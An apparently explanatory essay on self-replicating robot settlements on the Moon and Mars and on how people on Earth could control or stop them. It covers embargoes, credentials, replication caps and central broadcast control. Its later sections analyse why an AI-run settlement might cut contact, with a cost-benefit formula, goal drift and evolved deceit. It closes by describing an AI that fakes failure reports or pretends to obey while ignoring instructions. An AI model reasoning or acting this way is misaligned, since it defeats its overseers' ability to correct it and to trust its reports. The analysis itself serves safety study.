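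| Salotti | 110 | Simple technology, no robots | People would work less, but someone would have to make the robots |
| Impey | 5,000 | A population that lasts | Little change if the limit is reproduction |
| Handmer | 1 million | Modern industry, heavily automated | Far fewer people if machines could do nearly all the work |

If AI could do all the practical work, the settlement would need fewer people, because the shortage of working hours that Salotti describes would largely disappear. The minimum population would then depend on reproduction, and he cites a simulation in which a starting group of more than 98 people could last for many generations. But the settlement would need more industry to supply the robots with chips and motors, which Salotti left out to keep his settlement small.

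Handmer thinks complete automation is never the most efficient choice. He wrote this in 2018, when skilled labour seemed certain to be scarce on Mars. If AI systems could do skilled work, the settlement would be short of robots, power and chips instead.

Nobody knows how many robots would be enough. In the slow version of the plan by Metzger and colleagues, an industry with only 60 humanoid robots makes everything locally, including chips. Handmer's comparison implies that this would take the work of 100 million people. Robots' ability to work around the clock could account for only a tiny part of that difference. Metzger and colleagues allowed four to eight robot-weeks to assemble an average machine, but they entered the share of electronics made on the Moon into their model as a target, so the model is not evidence that 60 robots could run a chip industry.

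Handmer also identifies a dangerous stage between about 1,000 and 100,000 people, when a city would be too large to evacuate and too small to support itself. If supplies stopped then, many residents could die. A settlement of robots would pass through a similar stage, but its owners would lose only machines.

### Could Earth come to depend on the settlement?

Earth could also come to depend on computers in space. Musk told Patel that within five years, SpaceX would launch more AI computing capacity each year than the total then on Earth, and he expected to launch a few hundred gigawatts a year. Patel estimated the world's present capacity at 20 to 25 gigawatts, and calculated that even 100 gigawatts a year would take about 10,000 Starship launches, more than one an hour. Starship is still making test flights, so five years is unrealistic, but a slower version of the plan could still create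 this dependence.

If computing in space became cheaper, companies would have less reason to build data centres and power stations on Earth. After a decade or two, they might not be able to replace the computing supplied from space quickly. Power equipment already takes years to obtain. Musk said gas turbines were sold out through 2030, largely because only three companies cast the blades and vanes.

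The effect of an interruption would depend on the product. Metzger and colleagues suggest that space industry could build satellites to beam solar power to Earth, and a city that relied on them could lose its electricity at once. Orbital computing capacity would decline more slowly if a lunar factory only stopped sending new satellites. If each satellite lasted five years, about a fifth of the capacity would disappear each year, so people on Earth would have some time to build replacements. Losing metal shipments would be the least urgent problem, because buyers could keep a stockpile.

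A settlement would gain influence from satellites only if it built or ran them. Under SpaceX's plan, Earth would send chips to a factory on the Moon, which would supply finished satellites, so a break in trade would hurt both sides. If the factory could later make its own chips while Earth still relied on its satellites, only Earth would have much to lose. Whoever controlled the settlement could then pressure people on Earth, who could no longer pressure the settlement by withholding supplies.

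## Could people on Earth still direct it or stop it?

People on Earth could direct a robot settlement by sending it instructions, or stop it by withholding something it needs. Withholding a vital part would work even if the machines ignored instructions, but only once the settlement's stock ran out. Both kinds of influence would probably weaken as the settlement grew, though at different speeds.

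### Supervising from a distance

If a robot on the Moon starts digging in the wrong place, an operator on Earth can stop it within seconds. Signals take between 6 and 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so an excavator there that shifts 10 tonnes an hour could move up to 7.5 tonnes of the wrong soil before a correction arrived. Operators can review what the machines on Mars did and change what they do next, but they can't catch a mistake as it happens. They would have to set limits in advance, such as where the machines may dig, and trust the software on Mars to keep to them.

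Operators would also depend on the settlement for their information. If one AI system ran the settlement and wrote the reports, a single fault could affect both. Cameras and power meters with their own radio link would let operators check the reports independently, and photographs from orbit would show new construction.

Sending an expedition takes much longer than sending a message. If trouble started on Mars just after a launch window closed, an expedition would wait 26 months for the next window and then fly for about six months. An industry that doubled every year would be more than six times as large by the time the expedition landed. The visitors might also need fuel from the settlement to get home.

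The Moon is only about three days away, which is one reason to try such systems there first. *Realization*, a chapter of NASA's 1980 summer study, recommended that the first self-replicating system to be studied in detail should be close to Earth, to save money and allow people to intervene. In an interview relayed by the Greek news site Newsbeast, Les Johnson, a former chief technologist at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, says that if something goes wrong at a settlement on the Moon, people can leave quickly and engineers can send spare parts at once.

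Even a command that arrives in time works only if the machines put it ahead of their other tasks. Von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, outlined a control system for a factory like the one in NASA's study. Its basic duty, which normally overrode every other requirement, was to keep the factory fully working. The system would also end growth at a planned capacity and reprogram faulty copies. Von Tiesenhausen was concerned with reliability, since a factory that shuts down at every disturbance is useless, but designers who adopted his priorities would have to make an explicit exception for an order to shut down.

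### What could people withhold?

Because a young settlement needs imported parts, people on Earth have a strong but slow way to control it. The 10,000 robots in the earlier example had enough spare processors to last 50 years if the fleet stayed the same size, and less than five if it kept doubling. An embargo would therefore limit growth long before it stopped the machines. It would also hurt any human residents, so people on Earth might be reluctant to impose it. The company shipping the parts would probably also own the settlement and lose money by stopping shipments, so a government might have to force it to stop.

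People on Earth could influence the machines faster through software. The machines could check every command and update for a credential, a secret digital key that proves the sender has authority. Withholding updates would do little at first, because the old software would keep running. Expiring permissions would work sooner, because if the machines needed a valid permission to build, their owners could stop construction by not renewing it.

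It is hard to choose how long a permission should last. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that copy themselves, cites the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between fighting robots. A robot's motors and weapons must shut off within one second of losing the remote-control signal. A rule like that would stop work on Mars at every gap in the relay service. Permissions there would also have to outlast solar conjunction, which can block commands for two or three weeks. With a 30-day permission, the machines could go on building for up to a month after people on Earth decided to stop them. If the industry doubled in size every year, it would grow by about 6 per cent in that month, far less than it would grow before an expedition could arrive.

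The settlement would also need a safe way to stop. If people lived there, the oxygen plant and the heating would have to keep running when the permission expired, while the mines and robot factories shut down. Designers would have to separate those systems from the start.

People on site could act without delay, check the machines' reports against what they saw, and disconnect a power cable by hand. This would work best while the base was small and the crew could survive without its computers. Ten people among 10,000 robots could inspect only a tiny part of the work, and they would hesitate to switch off machines that supplied their air. If robots went first, nobody would be on site during the years when the machines laid out the base and its controls.

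| Means of influence | How soon it could work at Mars | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding parts | When stocks run out, perhaps after years | Larger stocks, then local production |
| Withholding software updates | Slowly, as new problems arise | AI systems that maintain their own software |
| Letting permissions expire | Days to weeks | Control systems designed and built by the settlement itself |
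| Cutting off outside computing | Minutes | Local computers that can run the AI |
| People on site | At once | A base too big to inspect, or a crew that depends on the machines |
| Sending an expedition | About 6 to 32 months | More sites, further apart |

A settlement could probably write its own software and build simple controllers long before it could make advanced chips. For some years, then, people on Earth might have no quick way to stop the machines, even though the machines would eventually fail without shipments from Earth.

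### A limit on the number of copies

Some engineers would build the limits into the machines. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) borrows an idea from ageing cells. Our chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which shorten each time a cell divides. After roughly 50 divisions, they are too short for the cell to divide again.

In Ellery's design, each machine stores its building instructions in a block of memory with a tail of blank cells attached. Before a machine builds a copy, it physically removes one cell from its tail. It then gives the copy a tail of the same reduced length and transfers the instructions. Once a machine's tail is gone, it can no longer copy itself. If only the copy's tail were shortened, the original machine could go on making copies for ever.

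If every machine copies itself once per generation, the population doubles each time. A tail of n cells therefore allows at most

2^n

machines, including the original. With r copies per generation, the limit is (1 + r)^n.

| Cells in the first tail | One copy per generation | Two copies per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 13 | 8,192 | About 1.6 million |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 3.5 billion |
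| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 12 billion billion |

The limit depends heavily on the length of the tail. In the one-copy version, each extra cell doubles the maximum number of machines, and a tail as long as a human cell's would hardly limit the population. Ellery's example for the Moon is a population of about 1.5 million machines, which takes 13 generations if each machine makes two copies per generation, or 20 to 21 if each makes one.

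Making two copies per generation is quicker, but each machine then needs a second counter to track how many it has made. Ellery warns that if this counter failed, copying could run out of control, as cell division does in cancer. As a final safeguard, he suggests a stored program that would disable the machine's control circuits if it began a third copy. He considers the one-copy version reliable, and its safeguard is simpler, but the machines would multiply more slowly.

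The cap also limits replacements. Suppose the first machine has a tail of 20 cells, and ten generations of growth produce 1,024 machines with ten cells left each. If each machine lasts ten years and builds one replacement just before it wears out, the settlement can keep its size for about 110 years. After that, only new machines from Earth could replace the last generation. Repairs would lengthen this period, since the cap applies only to complete copies. The design would therefore make a settlement depend on Earth again after a delay its builders could choose.

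Ellery would store the instructions in magnetic cores, small rings that each hold one bit. The cores resist radiation, and the machines could make them from lunar materials. However, the densest version he describes holds only 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, the estimated 272 billion bits needed for NASA's proposed 1980 factory would fill about 109,000 cubic metres, enough to cover the factory floor to a depth of nearly ten metres. Ellery's machine would need a far shorter set of instructions or a denser memory.

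Nobody has built a self-replicating machine on which to test a built-in limit on replication. The closest practical comparison is plant breeders' attempts to stop engineered genes from spreading by making seeds that cannot germinate. Freitas and Merkle report that these attempts have had only limited success. Machines may be easier to control than plants, since engineers choose every part, but the experience with crops is a reason not to rely on a single built-in limit.

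Ellery doubts that runaway copying is realistic. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he said that machines could spread only as far as their resources allowed, and that he was partly trying to show the public that engineers were working on the problem. Freitas and Merkle add that real machines would probably wear out after making a number of copies, or that their owners would move them to other work.

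A cap on the number of robots helps prevent runaway replication, but it does not change the goals they pursue. A thousand misaligned robots could wreck a base without making another copy. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether machines might run out of control or fall into the wrong hands. People would need other safeguards against dangers such as misalignment and misuse.

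### Several safeguards at once

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben propose several safeguards for a lunar industry of self-copying machines. One is to make the machines depend on salt from Earth, which they would need to make silicone plastics, certain magnets and clear glass. Another is to keep tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium in a central store near the Moon's south pole. Whoever controlled the store could stop further copying by closing it, without waiting for Earth to act. The salt safeguard would not work on Mars, which has its own salt, and the central store would become a bottleneck as the number of machines grew.

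Other layers would keep the machines from changing. Their control circuits would have fixed settings, so they could not learn while working, and they could receive messages but not send them to one another. Ellery and Eiben admit that fixed settings are awkward, because printed circuits vary slightly and each one needs some adjustment.

Ellery and Eiben would also add error-correcting codes, extra bits that let a machine detect and repair mistakes when it copies its instructions. Spacecraft routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion. At that rate, a copy of the 272-billion-bit description would contain about 272 errors. They would like one in a million billion, at which only about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error. A million copies would still contain about 272 errors between them. Most would probably be harmless or stop a machine from working, but a few might change a machine's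 behaviour and be copied into the machines it builds. Better codes would therefore slow the goal drift caused by copying errors but not rule it out.

Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machines learn and evolve within limits, but they doubt that anyone could fully control the process. They argue that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives people a false sense of security. Their claim goes too far as a general rule, since an embargo that only slows a settlement still gives people time to respond, but it is a good warning against counting safeguards without testing them.

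### Keeping the instructions outside the machine

Robert Freitas, who co-edited NASA's 1980 study, and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle favour a different design, which they call the broadcast architecture. A central computer stores the plans for what the machines build and sends out simple instructions, which the machines carry out as each one arrives. The machines never hold the plans themselves, so copying ends if the computer stops sending instructions.

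Living cells work in a similar way. The nucleus keeps the DNA and sends out chemical messages, and millions of small structures called ribosomes use them to make proteins. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which researchers blocked one type of message and cut production of the corresponding protein by 98 per cent.

The design also allows simpler machines, and operators can switch them to a new product by sending new instructions. Freitas and Merkle developed the idea for microscopic assemblers, but they note that NASA's 1980 team had considered something similar on a larger scale. In one version, workers on Earth would run the lunar factory directly and supply the information it needed to copy itself. In another, a computer on the Moon would handle routine work under human supervision.

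Distance makes the strict version impractical on Mars. Suppose that building a robot takes 10,000 steps, and an operator on Earth has to see the result of each step before sending the next instruction. Waiting for signals would add about seven hours on the Moon, but between six weeks and ten months on Mars. Operators could send longer batches of instructions, but the machines would then hold more of the plan. To avoid that, the central computer would have to be on Mars or in orbit around it.

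Freitas and Merkle think their design is most clearly safe when people directly control the central computer. The design gives control to whoever sends the instructions. If an AI system on Mars ran the computer, the robots still could not copy themselves without the computer, but the design would give people on Earth no extra control.

### Who would control computing in satellites?

The same question applies to Jim Cantrell's prediction about SpaceX's robots. According to Newsbeast, the early SpaceX executive told the New York Post that it would make no sense to put a very powerful AI in every robot. He expects the AI to run on central computers in satellites. Newsbeast connects this with SpaceX's application to launch 100,000 satellites, which would supply computing for AI devices on Earth and at future bases in space. Gerut notes that Cantrell now runs another company, Phantom Space, so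 his comments are an informed guess about SpaceX's plans.

Computers on satellites near Earth could plausibly do the planning for robots on the Moon. Each robot would still need its own computer to keep its balance and grip tools, because a reply from a satellite would take more than two seconds, which is too long for these tasks. At Mars, a reply would take at least six minutes, so the planning computers would have to orbit Mars or sit on its surface.

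If the robots relied on AI running on satellites, several parties could stop them. The company that operated the satellites could cut off service to the robots, and a government with authority over the company could order it to. Engineers on Earth who held the satellites' credentials could shut down thousands of robots at once. This would be harder if every robot carried its own AI.

If an AI system managed the satellites as well as the robots, a switch that cut the link between them would be of little use. It would stop the robots' work on the ground, but the AI would keep running. People would also need a way to turn off the AI's computers, using controls that the AI did not operate.

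Central computing also concentrates the risk, since a bad update that might ruin a day's work for one robot could instead misdirect the whole fleet. Separate computers would give some protection, but less if they all ran copies of the same model.

Earth would have influence over the satellites only as long as it supplied their replacements or essential parts. Under SpaceX's plan for lunar factories, the chips would still come from Earth, and without them the settlement would gradually lose its computing as the satellites wore out. Once the settlement could make suitable chips and satellites itself, the power to shut off its computing could pass to whoever ran the factories.

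### Safety or resilience?

All of these safeguards keep people in control by making the settlement need something, so the settlement could also fail if it lost that thing by accident. For example, if a settlement depended on one item from Earth and had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing it through war, bankruptcy or a technical failure, the chance of losing it at least once in 50 years would be 39 per cent. With three such items that fail independently, the chance of losing at least one would be 78 per cent.

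The extra dependencies would make a deliberate shutdown more reliable. If withholding any one item had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the machines, withholding three would raise the chance to 99.9 per cent, again assuming that each works independently of the others. No choice of numbers removes the conflict between making the settlement easy to shut down and helping it survive accidents. Large stocks would help it survive an accident but would also delay a deliberate shutdown.

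Dependence slows growth as well. Ellery and Eiben considered making all new machines in one central factory, which would be easy to close. They rejected this as impractical because it would give up most of the benefit of self-replication.

The conflict is sharpest when the settlement is meant as insurance against the loss of Earth. The Foresight Institute drew up guidelines for molecular machines in 1999 and 2000, with help from Freitas and Merkle. Their central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, designers should also make replicators depend on an artificial ingredient or on broadcast instructions, give them end dates and keep audit trails of what they do. A city that could grow from Martian rock after the supply ships stopped would break the central rule.

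The guidelines were a response to the danger that tiny machines might consume life on Earth, and the Moon and Mars have no known life. *Realization* treats the room for replicators to multiply as an advantage of space. But replicators on Mars could still escape human control, which the rule is partly meant to prevent.

Designers could reduce the conflict by treating survival and growth separately. The settlement could make its own air, food and common spare parts without permission, but it would need approval or a component from Earth to build new robot factories. This would protect residents if supplies were interrupted, but the settlement could not expand if Earth were lost, and it would eventually run out of anything it could not make.

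Another option is to give final authority to people who live in the settlement. Residents could hold the credentials for new factories and the keys to the power station, so they would keep control if Earth were lost. They would need manual controls, their own sources of information and enough stored air to survive while the machines were switched off and repaired. If nobody lived in the settlement, its builders would have to either leave control on Earth, and accept that the settlement might fail if Earth were lost, or leave control to the machines.

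## Why might an AI-run settlement cut contact?

The AI systems in charge of a settlement might cut contact if people on Earth could interfere with their aims and had nothing left to offer them. But a settlement could also fall silent for more ordinary reasons, which people on Earth would have to rule out before concluding that the silence was deliberate.

### Five causes of silence

| Cause | What people on Earth would probably notice | What would help confirm it |
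|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Signals weaken, become garbled or stop, perhaps on one link only | Damage or repair work visible from orbit |
| Collapse on Earth | The settlement keeps transmitting, but few stations are listening | Signals reappear once somebody repairs an antenna on Earth |
| A decision by the owners or residents | Public reports stop, perhaps while coded messages continue | Company records and staff |
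| Gradual neglect | Reports become shorter, later and rarer over several years | Maintenance logs full of postponed repairs |
| A decision by the AI | Independent links stop together while construction continues | No repair long after one should have been possible |

A camera in orbit could show whether the settlement was still working. If the reactor had gone cold and nothing moved, the machines had probably failed. If new buildings kept appearing, a broken radio would be an unlikely explanation for the silence, because machines that can build a factory should be able to repair a radio.

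The number of links that failed would be another clue. Suppose a settlement has three transmitters, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same month is one in a million. Losing them together would suggest a shared cause, such as a power cut, a faulty software update or a decision to cut contact.

Observers on Earth could still misjudge why a settlement went quiet. An AI that cut contact deliberately could first send a false report of a failing battery to delay a response. An obedient settlement could also look defiant. Freitas and Gilbreath wanted lunar machines to resist corrupt commands, whether from other machines or from outside. If the machines lost the digital key that identifies genuine orders, they would reject every message from Earth as a forgery, even though they were working as designed.

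An AI-run settlement could lose contact through neglect, which would be easy to miss because nobody would have decided to stop communicating. In *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, Richards, Cernev and colleagues imagine a maintenance system that a space company programs to cut costs and launch as often as possible. The system might disregard wear on the equipment until passengers died. Similarly, an AI rewarded for each tonne of metal it produced might keep postponing work on the antenna, since that work produces no metal.

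### The argument for a deliberate break

The case for expecting an AI to choose silence has four premises:

1. The AI systems in charge have lasting aims, which they pursue for years without new instructions.
2. Those aims differ from what people on Earth want.
3. Contact exposes the settlement to correction or attack, and either could stop the machines from achieving their aims.
4. Once imports end, the settlement has little to lose by falling silent.

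If all four are true, the machines have a reason to cut contact. They would not need to hate people or be conscious.

The claim that contact is a threat draws on research into instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

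*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win any games if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro expects such systems to store their data in several places, check it for errors, and defend themselves against intrusion and manipulation.

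The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. He thinks keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than survival, because it can copy itself or move to another machine. An AI on Mars might therefore tolerate losing half its robots to an embargo but resist a software update that changed its goals.

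People on Earth could use the radio link to send a shutdown command, an update with new goals or a hostile program. An AI with almost any lasting aim would therefore have some reason to close the link, though it might have stronger reasons to keep it open.

### When would silence pay?

A simple comparison shows how those reasons might balance. An AI that weighs costs and benefits would cut contact if

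V < p × L

where V is the value of contact to the AI, p is the chance that people will use the link to intervene, and L is what the AI would lose if they did. All three cover the same period, and V and L use the same units.

Suppose p is 5 per cent and L is 100, so the expected loss from staying in contact is 5. The AI keeps contact if it is worth 10 and cuts it if it is worth 2.

The end of imports could cause this change. If 8 of the 10 units came from imported chips, V would fall to 2 once the settlement made its own chips. The AI would then cut contact, although its goals had not changed. Its long record of cooperation would have given people no warning. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goals may turn on people as soon as its situation changes.

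Even an AI with modest aims might cut contact with Earth. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check its work, because each check slightly raises its confidence and it has nothing better to do. Similarly, if contact had no value to the AI, even a tiny risk of interference would be enough reason to end it.

People on Earth could influence the decision by reducing p, the chance of intervention. With V at 2, the AI would keep contact as long as p was below 2 per cent. But to get p that low, people might have to give up most attempts to correct the machines, and correcting them is much of the reason for keeping in touch.

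For a well-aligned AI, L could be zero or even negative, because the AI would welcome corrections that helped it do what its makers wanted. It would then have no reason to cut contact, even if it needed nothing from Earth.

### Would the machines have different aims?

A machine can be intelligent without having aims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an AI could not play chess, manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that every capable AI must pursue goals. But he expects people to build more goal-pursuing systems, because a machine that can carry out long plans can replace human labour.

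A settlement gives designers an especially strong reason to build machines with goals. Freitas and Gilbreath argued that because nobody could foresee every disturbance at a remote factory, its designers would have to give it goals and the ability to solve problems. Otherwise it would stop whenever something unexpected happened. A base on Mars that has to keep running during blackouts would need the same.

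Even so, the comparison of V with p × L assumes that an AI consistently chooses whatever best serves its goals. Tarsney uses this assumption in his model but is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way. A settlement run by many separate programs, each with a narrow job, might never weigh the overall value of contact.

It is harder to judge whether the AI's aims would differ from ours. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, people cannot rely on an AI becoming kind as it becomes clever. But the thesis only establishes that a clever AI with strange goals is possible, not that engineers trying to build a helpful one would fail.

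Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, kept felling them as fast as it could in new surroundings and destroyed the forest.

Thorstad thinks such errors will become rarer as AI systems learn from a wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

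The answer is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would behave after running a factory for 30 years in a place unlike anything in its training, since the agents in the key and tree examples also did well until their surroundings changed.

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will take power from humanity, which requires extreme misalignment. An AI that valued finishing its construction work a little too highly would be very unlikely to attack anyone, but it might ignore interruptions from Earth that delayed the work. His objections therefore apply more strongly to an AI takeover than to a settlement that stops answering.

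### Would they treat contact as a threat?

Agents do not always pursue what would be useful to them. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he does not plan to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI might find it useful to be free of interference but stay in contact because it thinks it would lose too much by cutting contact, or that doing so would be wrong.

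Gallow tested the theory of instrumental goals by supposing that an AI's desires were chosen at random. He then asked which choices it would be more likely to make than by chance. He found that it would tend to prefer leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

These tendencies give an AI reasons both to cut contact and to maintain it. Cutting contact would help it keep its present desires, and would leave less to chance if people on Earth were unpredictable. But an AI that wanted to keep its options open might stay in touch, because it could still cut contact later, but might not be trusted if it went silent and then tried to resume contact.

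Tarsney argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but he also proves that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. The choice between silence and contact may well be such a case. Silence protects the settlement from interference, while contact preserves trade and some influence over Earth. An AI that wanted to build telescopes undisturbed might choose silence, but one that wanted to sell satellites would stay in contact.

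Tarsney thinks the theory predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A new settlement with a few thousand robots would have nowhere near that much power. If its industry came to rival Earth's, the theory would be a better guide to what the settlement might do.

An agent may also let others change its goals. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would give up some of its goals to avoid being destroyed. People on Earth could hope for such bargains while the settlement still needed parts from them, but they would have much less to offer once it needed nothing from Earth.

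### What would silence cost the settlement?

A settlement that could make every part it needed might still want things from Earth, such as a better chip design, a new medicine for its residents or a rare metal. Earth has billions of people and most laboratories, so people there would probably keep making useful discoveries for a long time. Omohundro expects AI systems to seek information and to obtain resources through trade as well as less friendly methods.

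An AI-run settlement might cut contact because a message from Earth could contain a hostile program or an attempt at manipulation. The simplest mathematical models leave out this risk. In them, as Bostrom notes, information never has a negative value, because an agent can ignore anything it does not need. Knowledge from Earth would also be worth less to an AI that could do its own research. Trade and knowledge would therefore be good reasons to stay in touch for decades, but perhaps not permanently.

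An AI could also try to keep the benefits of contact without the risks by listening to Earth's broadcasts and never replying. It would receive public research and news but could not trade. Its silence would also do nothing to reassure people who wanted to know why the settlement had stopped answering.

Their suspicion could make silence more dangerous than contact. A silent settlement can still face an expedition or an attack, so the comparison should include q, the chance of intervention after a break. If the potential loss is the same in both cases, silence pays only if

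V < (p − q) × L

Suppose V is 2, p is 5 per cent and L is 100. An AI that ignored q would then cut contact. But if q is 4 per cent, the right-hand side is 1, which is less than V, so the AI is better off staying in touch. If q is higher than p, cutting contact leaves the AI worse off even when contact is worth nothing.

This deterrent would be strongest while the settlement was small. As its industry grew and people on Earth became less able to intervene, q would fall and cutting contact would become safer. Suspicion might therefore delay a break for years without preventing it.

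Trade could give an AI a reason to let people inspect its goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. A commitment that people could verify would still bind the AI after the trade became less valuable. However, nobody yet has a reliable way to read an AI's goals, so for now its trading partners would have to trust what it told them.

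### How could the machines' goals drift?

Even if the makers chose good goals at the start, copying errors, learning and selection could change them.

Copying errors matter more as the population grows. Suppose one copy in a million introduces an error that nobody detects. If each machine builds one successor for 40 generations, the chance that the last machine has inherited any error is about 40 in a million, which is negligible for most purposes.

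If every machine instead makes one copy in each generation, 40 generations produce about 1.1 trillion machines, of which about 1.1 million will have been altered when they were built. If altered machines reproduce as well as the rest, their descendants will inherit the errors, and about 22 million machines, or 0.002 per cent of the population, will carry one.

The danger is a rare error that changes what a machine pursues while leaving it able to reproduce. Limiting copying to 20 generations would make this less likely, because there would be only about a million machines and typically one copying error.

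Learning could change goals faster. An animal's genes do not carry what it learns, because the brain cannot rewrite DNA. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that a self-replicating machine could have access to both what it has learned and the instructions it inherited. A robot that learned to put off reading messages from Earth, because they usually interrupted its work, could pass the habit on to every machine it built.

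Fixed rules might not prevent a settlement from cutting contact. The NASA team considered building rules of conduct into a machine's hardware, but a machine that could repair its own circuits might also be able to rewire them. Leaving the rules out of the instructions it copies would not necessarily hide them, because the machine could inspect its own structure. The team concluded that a machine would probably need to form new concepts, inspect itself, write programs and alter its own hardware to find and disable its own off switch.

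### Selection, kinship and deceit

Selection can act on machines even if they aren't intelligent. If one machine neglected its other duties to make copies of itself, and the copies inherited this habit, its descendants could eventually outnumber the rest. Freitas and Gilbreath thought that theories of how evolution shapes social behaviour might apply better to machines than to people, because a machine's behaviour is in its program, while biologists struggle to find a gene for selfishness.

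Suppose a self-replicating machine happens to repair machines like itself and dismantle others. Its type will leave more copies, so after several generations the whole population may favour kin, although nobody programmed it to. Machines would then benefit from a signal that identified relatives. A machine that faked the signal could get free repairs and energy, and use what it saved to make more copies of itself. Machines that could detect the fakes would then do better. Deceit could spread this way without any machine intending to deceive.

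The same process could weaken contact with Earth. Suppose most machines spend a tenth of their effort on reports and exports, so their number grows by 90 per cent a year, while a rare type skips this work and doubles every year. If one machine in a million is of the rare type at the start, that type will take about 270 years to make up half the population. If the other machines spend half their effort on reports and exports, it will take only 48 years. Selection this slow would give inspectors time to notice it, if inspections continue.

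Cooperation can spread too, because a machine that helps an unrelated one at little loss to itself may later receive help in return. Freitas and Gilbreath, following the biologist Robert Trivers, expect this where individuals live long, stay in contact and depend on each other. Earth and a young settlement could meet all three conditions. Once independent, the settlement would no longer depend on Earth, and if it cut contact, only the condition of long life could still hold.

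The NASA team's account is speculation, since nobody has a population of self-copying machines to observe. It also applies only to machines that vary, compete and pass on their differences. A central factory that built every robot from one checked set of plans would leave very little variation for selection to act on. Error checking would also help, but engineers would have to monitor the machines' behaviour as well as their data. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that even a thermostat steers its surroundings towards a particular state, and that designers may not recognise every process in a machine that steers in this way.

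A sophisticated AI might resist drift on its own. If it wanted to keep its goals, it would have the same reasons as its makers to check its copies for errors. But it would preserve bad goals as carefully as good ones. Drift is therefore a greater danger with simple machines that reproduce independently, while a capable central AI is more likely to keep a mistake in its original goals.

### Would two planets drift towards war?

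Fear could also lead to a break in relations, even if nobody's goals had drifted. Remmelt (2023), in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, presents an argument by the writer Forrest Landry about human settlers. Landry thinks that slow communication would make the cultures of Earth and Mars diverge, and their technologies with them. Eventually, he argues, neither side could tell what weapons the other had, only that the other might destroy it without warning, so one would strike first.

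Landry expects this to take hundreds or thousands of years. He regards the outcome as inevitable, which several readers disputed. One, who writes as Larks, pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians showed no wish to attack Britain. People on Earth and Mars could watch the same news, study on each other's planets and send weapons inspectors. Landry answered that cultures and weapons changed far more slowly during the British Empire, and that modern media have not stopped societies from becoming polarised.

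Another reader, Daniel_Eth, doubted nearly every step of the argument. For example, one planet might have good enough technology to watch the other, or technology might stop advancing before Mars became self-sufficient. The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, and readers there added that a spy's report from Mars would arrive only 22 minutes later than one from a rival country on Earth.

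Readers also disagreed about whether striking first would help. One argued that defenders would see an attacking fleet days or months before it arrived. Another replied that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys from a distance, or capsules of a deadly virus. The long flight would still give the defenders more time than they would have in a nuclear war on Earth.

Landry's strongest point is that the two planets would not share the consequences of a war. A large nuclear attack on Earth could cause a winter that starved an attacker living there, but an attacker on Mars would escape it. This makes war more dangerous but not inevitable. If the risk were a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of war would be about 10 per cent within a century and 63 per cent within a thousand years. Inspections and treaties could keep reducing the annual risk, and the total might then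 stay low however long the two planets coexisted.

Some of the replies to Landry would be weaker for an AI-run settlement, because it would have no students or emigrants to exchange with Earth and its technology might change faster than inspectors could follow. But his argument does not favour cutting contact, because if the danger comes from not knowing what the other side has, losing contact would increase it.

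### Talking without obeying

An AI that wanted to avoid correction could do so without cutting contact. It could ignore every instruction while still sending weather reports, selling satellites and answering questions. It would keep most of the benefits of contact and would probably arouse less suspicion than if it went silent. It could reduce the main remaining risk, a harmful message, by passing everything from Earth through a separate computer that had no control over the machines.

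A capable misaligned AI would often do better to stay in contact than to cut it. It might even pretend to obey by reporting work it had not done. A settlement could thus escape human control without going silent and alerting people to the problem.

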